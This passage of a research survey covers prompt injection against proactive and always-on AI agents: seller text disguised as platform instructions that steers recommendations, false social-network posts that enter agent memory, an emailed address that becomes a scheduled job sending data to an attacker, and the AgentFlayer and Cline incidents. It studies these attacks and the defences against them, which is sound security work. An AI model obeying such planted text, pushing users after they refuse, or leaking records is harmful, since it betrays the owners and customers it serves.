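A plan written from the user's request for a summary has no step that sends anything, so neither a forged approval nor an ordinary business email could trigger a reply. A gate like Progent's should give the same protection if its policy for the task allows only reading. The attacker could still corrupt the summary, perhaps by making it report a promise the user never made.

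This assumes that the planner works only from the request for a summary. In the forged-approval test, the system prompt also gave the assistant general permission to send emails when appropriate, and most of these defences treat the system prompt as trusted. A planner that took this permission into account might add a branch that sends a reply if the user has approved one. The quarantined model would judge whether the user had approved a reply, and the forged message could cause the plan to take that branch.

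The delegations to colleagues are easier to protect than the results suggest. Ethan's instruction could become a routine that runs when Olivia writes, produces a report if she asks for one and refers everything else to Ethan. The routine wouldn't include the tool for approving expenses. Likewise, the routine for the paralegals would have no step for writing to outside lawyers. Noah's instruction would still be ambiguous, but he could decide once, when he approved the routine, whether "update" includes changing a priority, so the agent wouldn't have to decide under pressure from each new message.

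Routines would not stop someone impersonating Olivia from getting the reports she is entitled to, which in the test scenario include payroll summaries. The routine also has to be correct, and a language model writing it might read the delegation too broadly, as the agents did. The model would at least write the routine before seeing the colleague's request, and the results with an explicit limit suggest that one more sentence from the user would help. Nobody has measured how accurately models turn casual delegations into rules.

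Some scenarios also include a broader instruction. In one, Alice says she has a busy week and asks the assistant to use its judgement on routine matters. She later gives it specific permission to book meetings for her colleague Bob. A routine could enforce the specific permission, but not the general instruction.

### Three kinds of proactive agent

Wang and colleagues used three existing research systems that give an agent more initiative than an email assistant has.

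The first is *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (PARE; Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which simulates a phone to test assistants that offer help while a simulated user works. The user must move through the apps screen by screen and sees shortened notifications, while the assistant can call any app's functions directly and sees notifications in full. The assistant starts in an observing mode with read-only tools. At each turn, it can wait or send the user a proposal. If the user accepts, an executor with access to every tool takes the proposal as its task. If the user declines, the assistant goes back to observing.

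TGL, short for temporal graph learning, decides when to wake an agent. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, point out that running a language model for every check is slow and expensive, even when the answer is to stay silent. One desktop assistant makes 240 checks an hour by default. They replace these checks with a small neural network that works in four steps:

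1. Ordinary code turns the user's activity into a graph, which links each event to the files, apps, web pages and searches it involved.
2. The network passes information along these links, so that repeated edits to one file, for instance, reinforce each other.
3. It estimates the probability that the latest event calls for help, and scores how relevant each linked item is.
4. If the probability is at least 0.5, it wakes a language model and passes on up to 20 of the items.

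Each decision takes about 11 milliseconds. Adding TGL improved all 14 language models that Liu and colleagues tested on a benchmark of desktop activity. The average gain was 16.7 points on F1, a score that combines missed opportunities and false alarms.

The network doesn't follow instructions, so planted text can't directly control it. But its input includes the text of events and the names of files and pages, so someone who controls those might be able to push the probability over the threshold. Liu and colleagues use the same threshold for every kind of help, whereas Horvitz's rule raises the threshold when unwanted help would do more harm.

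*ProPerSim* (2025) focuses on personal recommendations. Its assistant retrieves information about a simulated user from earlier exchanges, makes suggestions, and learns from the user's feedback which to make in future.

### A seller who steers the recommendation

In Wang and colleagues' test, the user has to choose between three products, such as grocery memberships or software for routing requests to a company's servers. A public record lists each product's price, features and limitations. The user's private information includes four firm requirements, some preferences and past experience. The seller controls only the text attached to its own product.

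In the full attack, the seller disguises its text as an instruction from the platform. The instruction is for the agent to keep the product as its recommendation, connect it to the user's private needs, and offer further help with it. The seller doesn't know those needs, so the agent has to find them and make the case itself.

The test covers 24 kinds of task, two user profiles for each and three levels of product quality, which gives 144 cases. GPT-5 was the assistant, and six language models took turns as the user. The table shows how often the user chose the seller's product, averaged over the six:

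| System | Neutral text | Full attack | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARE | 9.5% | 86.9% | 77.4 |
| TGL | 15.9% | 62.8% | 47.0 |
| ProPerSim | 27.0% | 60.6% | 33.7 |

The attack worked in all 18 combinations of system and user model. With five other models as the assistant and GPT-5 as the user, the average gains were 27.9, 32.9 and 26.7 points. Those percentages are consistent with 48 cases per condition, a third as many as in the main test.

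These agents had less discretion than the word "proactive" suggests. Each user already had a decision to make and had delegated it to the agent. In TGL, GPT-5 recommended one of the products in nearly every case, so the network must almost always have triggered it. The experiment therefore shows what an attacker can do once an agent is helping, but not whether an attacker can choose when it steps in.

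The tasks were synthetic, and a language model scored the results with some human checks. Language models also played the users, and real people may be harder or easier to persuade. The rates are therefore better evidence that the attack can work than of how often it would work in practice.

### How much of the gain is harmful

GPT-5's 77.4-point gain in PARE probably overstates the harm. With neutral text, GPT-5 recommended the seller's product in 42.9% of cases but correctly connected it to the user's private needs in only 0.2%, probably because it had not read the user's notes. The attack directed it to read them, so some of the extra sales may have come from the agent doing a part of its job that it had skipped. The five other assistants usually made this connection when they recommended the product, even without an attack, and their average gain in PARE was much smaller. A fairer comparison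 would direct the unattacked agent to read the notes too.

The average also includes cases in which the seller's product was the best choice, where the user loses little by choosing it. The harm is clearest when the product met the user's firm requirements but was more expensive and worse in several respects. With GPT-5 as the assistant and neutral text, no user model chose such a product. Under attack, user models chose it in 50.0% to 89.6% of these cases in PARE, 12.5% to 58.3% in TGL and 16.7% to 29.2% in ProPerSim, depending on the model.

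In one of these cases, the unattacked agent compared three tools for routing requests and advised against one called Rivo, which cost more and had weaker monitoring. Under attack, the agent recommended Rivo. This was the wrong recommendation, although the agent's explanation that Rivo suited the user's existing set-up was correct. The user accepted the agent's offer to prepare the configuration.

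### Why personal reasons matter most

With GPT-5 as both assistant and user in PARE, the user chose the product in 43.8% of cases when the assistant was directed only to favour it. Also directing the assistant to connect the product to the user's private needs raised this to 79.9%. Adding only an offer of further help to the first direction lowered the rate from 43.8% to 34.0%. With all three, the user chose the product in 88.2% of cases.

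The user could still choose a product the agent hadn't recommended, and did so fairly often when the proposal was impersonal. When the agent only favoured the product, it recommended a rival in 2.1% of cases, but the user chose a rival in 25.7%. Under the full attack, the user chose a rival in 1.4%.

The personal proposals might have worked only because they contained more detail. To check this, Wang and colleagues took 43 cases from PARE, froze the proposals and showed different versions to the simulated user without running the agent again:

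| Version of the proposal | Length in words | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the product | 446 | 55.8% |
| The same, shortened | 239 | 18.6% |
| The same, expanded | 970 | 60.5% |
| Wrong configuration for this user, expanded | 567 | 0% |
| Correctly connected to the user's needs | 338 | 90.7% |

More than doubling the length added less than five percentage points, or two of the 43 cases. A shorter proposal that matched the user's needs did far better than either. The simulated users rejected every proposal with the wrong configuration, so they were checking their firm requirements. This check does not protect them from a product that meets the requirements but is a poor choice.

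The effect was weaker in the other systems. Connecting the product to private needs added 16.7 points in TGL and 4.9 in ProPerSim, which already supplies the agent with information about the user. With Gemini 3 Pro as the assistant in PARE, the offer of further help mattered more than the personal connection.

### When the user says no

Wang and colleagues also tested conversations of up to five exchanges in PARE, on 25 tasks where the user had good reasons to refuse. For example, an outside organisation wanted the user to attend an event or take on unpaid work. The user could read the organisation's notice, but only the agent could read its metadata, which contained the attacker's instruction disguised as a preference the user had saved.

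With GPT-5 on both sides, the agent supported the organisation's goal at some point in 92% of conversations, up from 32% without the attack. After the user resisted, the agent's next reply still supported the goal 31.3% of the time, up from 20.8%. The user gave full approval in six of the 25 tasks, up from two.

In one conversation, with Gemini 3 Pro as the agent, a software company wanted to publish a sentence from the user's thank-you message, and the user refused. The attacked agent pointed out that the quote needn't mention the user's employer and asked them to reconsider. When the user refused again, the agent accepted. Without the attack, the agent drafted a refusal straight away.

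In all five pairings of agent and user models, the agent kept pushing more often when it was attacked. The attack affected final decisions much less. Across the five pairings, full approvals rose from 5 to 12 of 125 conversations, but they increased only in the three pairings where GPT-5 played the user. They fell from one to zero with Gemini 3 Pro as the user and stayed at zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

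### Why an action gate would allow it

Wang and colleagues did not test any defence, leaving that to future work. An ordinary action gate would have little to block, because the agent only reads what it already has permission to read and then sends the user a recommendation. The user will have approved any order it later places.

PARE already has a strict gate, since its assistant can only read and make proposals until the user accepts one. This would have prevented the unauthorised emails in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests, unless the user had been persuaded to accept them. But the gate depends on the user's judgement, which the seller's attack targets. PARE's measures of success don't reveal the problem. One of them is the share of proposals that users accept, so the attack appeared to improve the assistant when it raised acceptance from 27.4% to 88.2% in tests where GPT-5 recommended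 the seller's product to a GPT-5 user.

A fixed plan might help more than a gate here, because the user has asked for a choice. The plan could have a quarantined model read each product's public record separately and return only its price and a fixed list of features. The planner or ordinary code could compare these with the user's requirements. The seller's additional text would never reach the component making the recommendation. If one quarantined model read all three products together and returned the name of the best, the seller could still influence the answer. The plan would also need a source of product facts that sellers can't alter. Wang and colleagues' test provides one, but many real markets don't.

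The danger returns once the user accepts a proposal. PARE's executor takes the accepted proposal as its task, so a CaMeL agent in that role would treat the text as a trusted query, even though the model that wrote it had read the seller's instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues found the same weakness when one CaMeL agent passed a request to another. A user who accepts a proposal endorses what they noticed and understood, but they may miss a detail in more than 300 words of text. A safer design would build the executor's task from a few fields that the user had confirmed, such as the product, price and configuration, and label the rest as untrusted.

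Nobody appears to have published a test of a fixed plan or an action gate on a proactive agent by early October 2026, though a recent or little-known one may exist. PARE would suit such a test because it already separates the agent that reads from the one that acts. Researchers could run CaMeL as the executor and compare the effects of attacks when it receives the whole proposal and when it receives only the confirmed fields.

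## Always-on agents in use

Most of the experiments described so far lasted for a single task or conversation. An always-on agent runs for weeks or months, so malicious text it reads can affect its actions long after the attacker has stopped taking part. Much of the research on this problem concerns OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that spread quickly in early 2026.

### One process with the owner's authority

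Owners run the OpenClaw agent on their own computers and talk to it through services such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) describes it as a single process that runs continuously under the owner's identity. It handles messages, keeps a long-term memory, runs scheduled jobs and can execute shell commands. It also loads skills, which are extensions that the owner downloads or the agent writes. Emails, group chats, web pages and shared documents all feed the memory that the agent consults when its owner asks for something.

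*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) calls such agents "insecure by default" because they combine untrusted input, autonomous action, extensions and privileged access. A developer could manage each of these alone, but together they let a sentence in a web page trigger a command on the owner's computer. The paper proposes design principles and contains no measurements.

OpenClaw's agent can use the whole computer when its owner messages it privately, while in group chats it runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access. The project's threat model treats every channel except the owner's direct messages as untrusted. But OpenClaw's security guidance assumes one trusted operator for each installation, and warns that the software doesn't protect users of a shared agent from each other's attacks.

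### The background check

OpenClaw's heartbeat feature wakes the agent at regular intervals, every 30 minutes by default, according to the project's *Heartbeat* documentation page. The software sends the model a fixed prompt, and the agent can then use its tools to look for anything that needs attention. If it finds something, it alerts the owner. If not, it replies with a code word and the software discards the reply, so the owner sees nothing.

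The model receives the heartbeat prompt as an ordinary user message. The prompt is trustworthy because OpenClaw's developers or the owner wrote it, but a general instruction to check for anything important gives a planner little information about which actions to plan. CaMeL could write a program that reads the inbox and alerts the owner, but not one that handles whatever it finds there.

By default, the heartbeat runs in the same session as the owner's conversation, so the agent can mention something it has found and then discuss it. Text from a background check also stays in the model's context when the owner next asks a question.

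### False information that reaches memory

In *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted false information containing no instructions in this background text, and tested whether it stayed in the session, entered long-term memory and affected the agent's later answers.

The experiment used MissClaw, a purpose-built private copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Its five OpenClaw agents all ran Claude Haiku 4.5 but had different personalities, from bold to sceptical. The false posts covered nine cases. Three recommended a version of a real software package with a known security flaw, three promoted the riskier of two fictional financial products, and three cited academic papers that don't exist. After an agent had read a post in the background, the user asked it a question on the same subject, and a language model judged whether the answer followed the post.

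In the first experiment, the question came straight after the background check, in the same session. When a moderator had written the post and every comment agreed with it, the post misled the bold agent in 61.1% of runs and the sceptical one in 16.7%. The average across all five agents was about 47%. Giving them a web search tool lowered this only to 44%, partly because the agents could choose not to use it.

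The comments mattered more than whether the poster was a moderator. The effect fell sharply when at least one comment expressed doubt, but a post from an ordinary account remained persuasive if the comments all agreed. An attacker who can't become a moderator can still fake agreement by opening several accounts.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the information would survive into a new session. After the background check and some unrelated tasks, the user asked the agent to save what it had learned, in one of four ways, or made no such request. In one version of the test, the agent had gone directly to the false post. In a more realistic version, it browsed a feed in which one post in 20 was false, and OpenClaw could trim older material from the context as usual. The table gives results without web search:

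| User's request | Saved, single post | Misled later, single post | Saved, mixed feed | Misled later, mixed feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Jot down anything interesting | 26.7% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 4.4% |
| Save what you learned to your notes | 40.0% | 24.4% | 17.8% | 11.1% |
| Save everything important to memory | 64.4% | 42.2% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Review the session and update the memory file | 91.1% | 75.6% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

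The highest rates occurred only with both a direct visit to the false post and an explicit request to update the memory file. In the mixed feed, even that request led to a misleading answer in only 17.8% of runs, or 11.1% with web search. The percentages are consistent with 45 runs for each figure, so 17.8% would be eight runs. The first row serves as a control, since the agents didn't give the wrong answers when nothing had entered their memory.

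False memories are a particular problem for prompt-injection defences. OpenClaw loads its long-term memory file into the system prompt at the start of each session, and designs such as FIDES treat the system prompt as trusted. A stranger's claim saved to memory can therefore end up in the part of the context that the defence protects least. To prevent this, the system would have to label each memory with its original source and keep that label when loading the file.

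An action gate would not have changed these results, because the harm was bad advice. It could help if the agent installed the flawed package itself and the version number still carried a label showing that it came from the social network.

### What OpenClaw changed afterwards

Zhang and colleagues tested the version of 24 January 2026. A later update removed from the session's transcript any background checks that found nothing to report. They argue that the wider risk remains because the model still processes background text in the same context as the owner's conversation.

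In March, OpenClaw gained an option to run each check in a fresh session. George Zhang's note on the change (2026), also titled *Heartbeat*, gives cost as the reason. Without the conversation history, a check uses about 2,000 to 5,000 tokens instead of 100,000. The option also keeps background text out of the owner's conversation, but it is still off by default.

The default prompt is now narrower. It directs the agent to follow a short checklist, if there is one, and not to infer tasks from old chats. Owners who want regular inbox reviews have to schedule them separately. This makes a default installation more like a standing-instruction agent than a proactive one. However, the agent can rewrite its checklist during a check, so a stranger's email it has just read could influence the instructions for every later check, although the study did not test this.

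### A trusted request that uses an attacker's address

Maloyan and Namiot searched OpenClaw's source code, as of 27 April 2026, for what they call *sleeper channels*. In these, untrusted text enters through one channel, persists as a memory, skill, scheduled job or file, and later takes effect through another.

The main example begins with an email that recommends a daily health check and gives a web address for its reports. The agent summarises the email in a note that includes the address. Days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the health check from that email. The agent finds the note and creates a scheduled job that sends reports to the attacker's address.

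OpenClaw lets only the owner create scheduled jobs, but this rule doesn't help because the owner did ask for one. A separate feature prompts the owner to approve shell commands, but creating a scheduled job isn't one. Security researchers call an agent in this position a "confused deputy", because it uses its owner's authority to serve someone else.

The attack works like the one on Bob's address, except that days pass between the email and the request. A fixed plan would not prevent it, and CaMeL's policies could prevent it only if the address had kept its provenance label while in memory. Without the label, the address would look like information the agent already had.

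Maloyan and Namiot confirmed in the code that OpenClaw would accept such a job. The attack requires the owner to have enabled the scheduler and outbound network access, which go beyond their baseline configuration. They sketch three other attacks, which use a skill installed from a group chat, a memory that leads to private data being emailed out, and a change to a file that runs whenever the owner opens a terminal. Each includes steps they have not confirmed.

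The researchers did not measure how often the complete attack succeeds, but have set out a plan for a later study. In a small test of the last step, they gave a leading model, which they don't name, the owner's request, the stored note and OpenClaw's standard warning about untrusted content. The model created the job with the attacker's address in 19 of 20 trials. A two-stage version produced the attacker's result in 7 of 10.

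With so few trials, the true rate for the first version could be anywhere from about 75% to nearly 100%, and for the second from about 35% to 93%. The test didn't measure how often an email would get into memory, or how often an owner would later ask about it. But the results suggest that a written warning is a weak defence when the owner has asked for exactly what the attacker described.

### A gate that keeps track of sources

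Maloyan and Namiot propose an action gate that records the source of everything the model can read or write, including memories, skills, files and scheduled jobs. Each item has tags for the channel, person and device it came from, and anything derived from it inherits those tags, as in CaMeL. The text of a tool call is also an item, so it keeps an email's tags even if the agent rewords the email's contents.

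Before a consequential action *a*, the gate collects the tags of everything that has appeared in the model's context since the session began. These tags make up sources(a), and the gate allows the action only if

sources(a) ⊆ trusted sources, or the owner has approved *a*

Consequential actions include sending messages, using the network, running skills, changing the schedule and writing most files. The gate blocks any action whose inputs it cannot trace. It applies the Biba rule, as FIDES does, but extends it to material that outlasts a session. In the health check example, the sources include whoever sent the email, so the gate blocks the job unless the owner approves it.

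Approval is a strict form of endorsement. The gate computes a digital fingerprint from the type of action, its arguments, its destination, the inputs that led to it and the device it will run on. The owner approves that fingerprint through a separate channel the model can't write to. Each approval expires after a set time and works only once, whereas PerMIT's approvals are reusable. If the agent changes one character of the web address, the fingerprint no longer matches and the gate blocks the action.

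Maloyan and Namiot prove a soundness theorem. Every action that the gate allows either has only trusted sources or has a fresh approval from the owner for that exact action. The theorem assumes seven conditions:

- Everything the agent reads or writes passes through one of ten checkpoints.
- Source tags come from authenticated channels, and the model can't edit them.
- The gate can list everything that may have influenced an action, or else it blocks the action.
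- Approvals arrive only through a hardware-protected channel that the model can't use.
- Each approval carries a signature or similar proof that an attacker can't forge.
- The gate keeps a permanent record of used approvals, so none can work twice.
- An attacker can't find two different actions with the same fingerprint.

The researchers have built five of the ten checkpoints, which cover the creation of scheduled jobs, and tested them with stand-ins for parts of OpenClaw. The gate blocked the attacker's job and allowed a job that was based only on the owner's instructions. They have not deployed the gate or tested it against an adaptive attacker. OpenClaw's maintainers had previously declined a proposal for similar defences.

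The theorem also doesn't cover the owner's judgement. The owner can see the web address before approving the job, but may have no way to tell whether it is the right one.

### How many approvals the owner would face

Maloyan and Namiot don't measure how much work the gate would create for the owner, but their rule allows a rough estimate. In a shared session, once the agent reads one untrusted email, every consequential action that follows needs the owner's approval, including those the owner asks for directly. If background checks run in fresh sessions, the owner's requests don't need approval unless they draw on something untrusted, such as a memory of an email.

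Suppose the agent checks untrusted mail every 30 minutes, which makes 48 checks a day, and the owner also asks for 20 consequential actions. If the agent takes an average of *c* consequential actions in each check, the number of approvals per day is

48c + 20 in a shared session, or 48c with fresh sessions

| Actions by the agent | Approvals a day, shared session | Approvals a day, fresh sessions |
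|---|---|---|
| One in every four checks | 32 | 12 |
| One in every check | 68 | 48 |
| Three in every check | 164 | 144 |

These levels of activity are assumptions. Sixty-eight approvals a day is about one every 14 minutes for an owner who is awake for 16 hours. If the owner approved one in a hundred requests without reading it, about five a week would go through unread.

Read literally, the rule would require even more approvals. Sending a message is a consequential action, and the rule has no exception for messages to the owner, so the agent might need approval to report an urgent email. It might also need approval to call some external tools, possibly including the one that fetches the mail. Approving the daily health check doesn't cover the reports it sends later, so the owner might have to approve each of those too.

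The owner could reduce the number of approvals by marking some people as trusted. But anyone who took over a trusted person's account and device could then direct the agent without approval. Trusted senders in FIDES create a similar risk.

### When a stranger's message starts the agent

OpenClaw can also start a run whenever an email arrives. In a note on a code change, *fix(security): prevent prompt injection via external hooks (gmail, webhooks)*, Çiçekçi explains that OpenClaw used to pass each email's body to the agent as a trusted prompt. In effect, a stranger's email became the trusted query, so CaMeL would not have helped.

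The change added markers and a warning around the email. OpenClaw's *Gmail PubSub triggers* now also recommends sending each email to a separate reader agent, which runs in its own sandbox and has almost no tools. The reader writes a summary, which by default goes only to a log. But the automatic set-up doesn't create this agent, so owners have to configure it themselves.

OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* suggests that a reader agent can pass its summaries to the main agent. Unlike the privileged model in the Dual LLM pattern, the main agent reads the summary, so planted text that remains in the summary could still influence the agent. The documentation advises owners to restrict which agents can message each other, because any agent can message any other by default.

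#### A customer service agent that emailed out its records

In 2025, Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* demonstrated an attack on a customer service agent built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. The researchers had copied the design from an agent that the consulting firm McKinsey built and Microsoft promoted. Any email to the agent's inbox started a run, in which the agent looked up the customer's details and forwarded the request to the right member of staff.

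The researchers first sent an email that made the agent reveal the names of its data sources and tools. Further emails made it send them a file of customer account contacts and then dozens of records from Salesforce, the company's customer database. Nobody had to click on or approve anything.

No user had made a request, so Task Shield would have had no user goals to compare the actions with. But the company had given the agent a job narrow enough to write as a fixed routine, which would look up one customer, find the responsible employee in the company's own list and forward the message. The routine would have no step for replying to the sender with customer records. A confidentiality policy like the one in FIDES would also have blocked the leak, because the attacker had no permission to read the records. With either defence, a stranger could still waste employees' time with false requests.

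Zenity Labs advises companies to specify which addresses can trigger an agent. This works for an internal assistant, but a customer service agent usually has to accept mail from unknown senders.

Microsoft rated the vulnerability critical and issued a fix two months after Zenity Labs reported it, and the attack emails then stopped working. The researchers concluded from their own tests that the fix was mainly a filter for injected instructions, and they expect differently worded attacks to get through. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) calls the report sobering but notes that security researchers often exaggerate. The demonstration used a replica with simplified data, so no real customer records leaked.

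A later case may have followed a similar pattern. Claw Times, drawing on other news outlets, reports that Capsule Security used text in a web form to make a Copilot Studio agent send customer data to an attacker. Microsoft patched the flaw in January 2026. It is unclear from the report whether submitting the form started the agent or the agent read the submission later.

#### A ticket that could run commands

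The other well-documented case involves Cline, an open-source coding assistant. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers set up an AI agent to sort and answer new GitHub issues, which users file to report bugs and request features. According to Khan's *Clinejection*, anyone with a GitHub account could exploit this agent through prompt injection until 9 February 2026.

A new issue started the agent automatically. Willison (2026) explains that the agent could run shell commands and write files, and that its prompt included the issue's title. An attacker could therefore put instructions in the title. Khan found that this could expose the credentials used to publish Cline's software.

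The maintainers had given the agent a standing instruction, and no user had asked it to handle a particular issue. A fixed plan would have protected them only if the planner had seen that instruction but not the issue title. An action gate could have limited the agent to reading issues, labelling them and posting comments, which was probably enough for most of this work. Source labels would also have blocked shell commands once the title had entered the context.

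On 17 February, someone used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. The only change was a script that also installed OpenClaw, an always-on agent that users had not asked for (Cline's summary, quoted in skybrian, *Postmortem*, 2026). Cline published a corrected version about eight hours later. Cline says the unauthorised version contained no malicious code, but OSV's public vulnerability database lists it as malicious (*MAL-2026-1380*, 2026).

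The timing suggests a connection with the flaw Khan found. But The Hacker News (2026) reported that it was unclear who had published the package, so the release alone does not prove that someone used prompt injection to steal the credential.

### How often this happens

These reports show that such attacks are possible, but not how common they are. Researchers choose which products to test, and companies don't always disclose what they find. The AI Incident Database lists five reports for the unauthorised Cline release, but they all describe the same event. Such records also don't include how many agents are in use or how many emails and tickets they handled without a problem.

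Some attacks are also much easier to notice than others. Many people can see an unauthorised software release, but an owner may never discover that a false claim in the agent's memory came from a stranger's post. A lack of known incidents could mean that attacks are rare or that nobody has detected them.

To estimate how often attacks succeed, researchers would need records from a known number of agents and a way to recognise successful attacks. If they checked 1,000 randomly chosen runs and found none, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of runs were affected. An agent that runs 48 times a day could still have up to about one successful attack a week at that rate. The estimate would apply only to the attackers active during the study, who might change their methods or send far more messages once they found something that worked.
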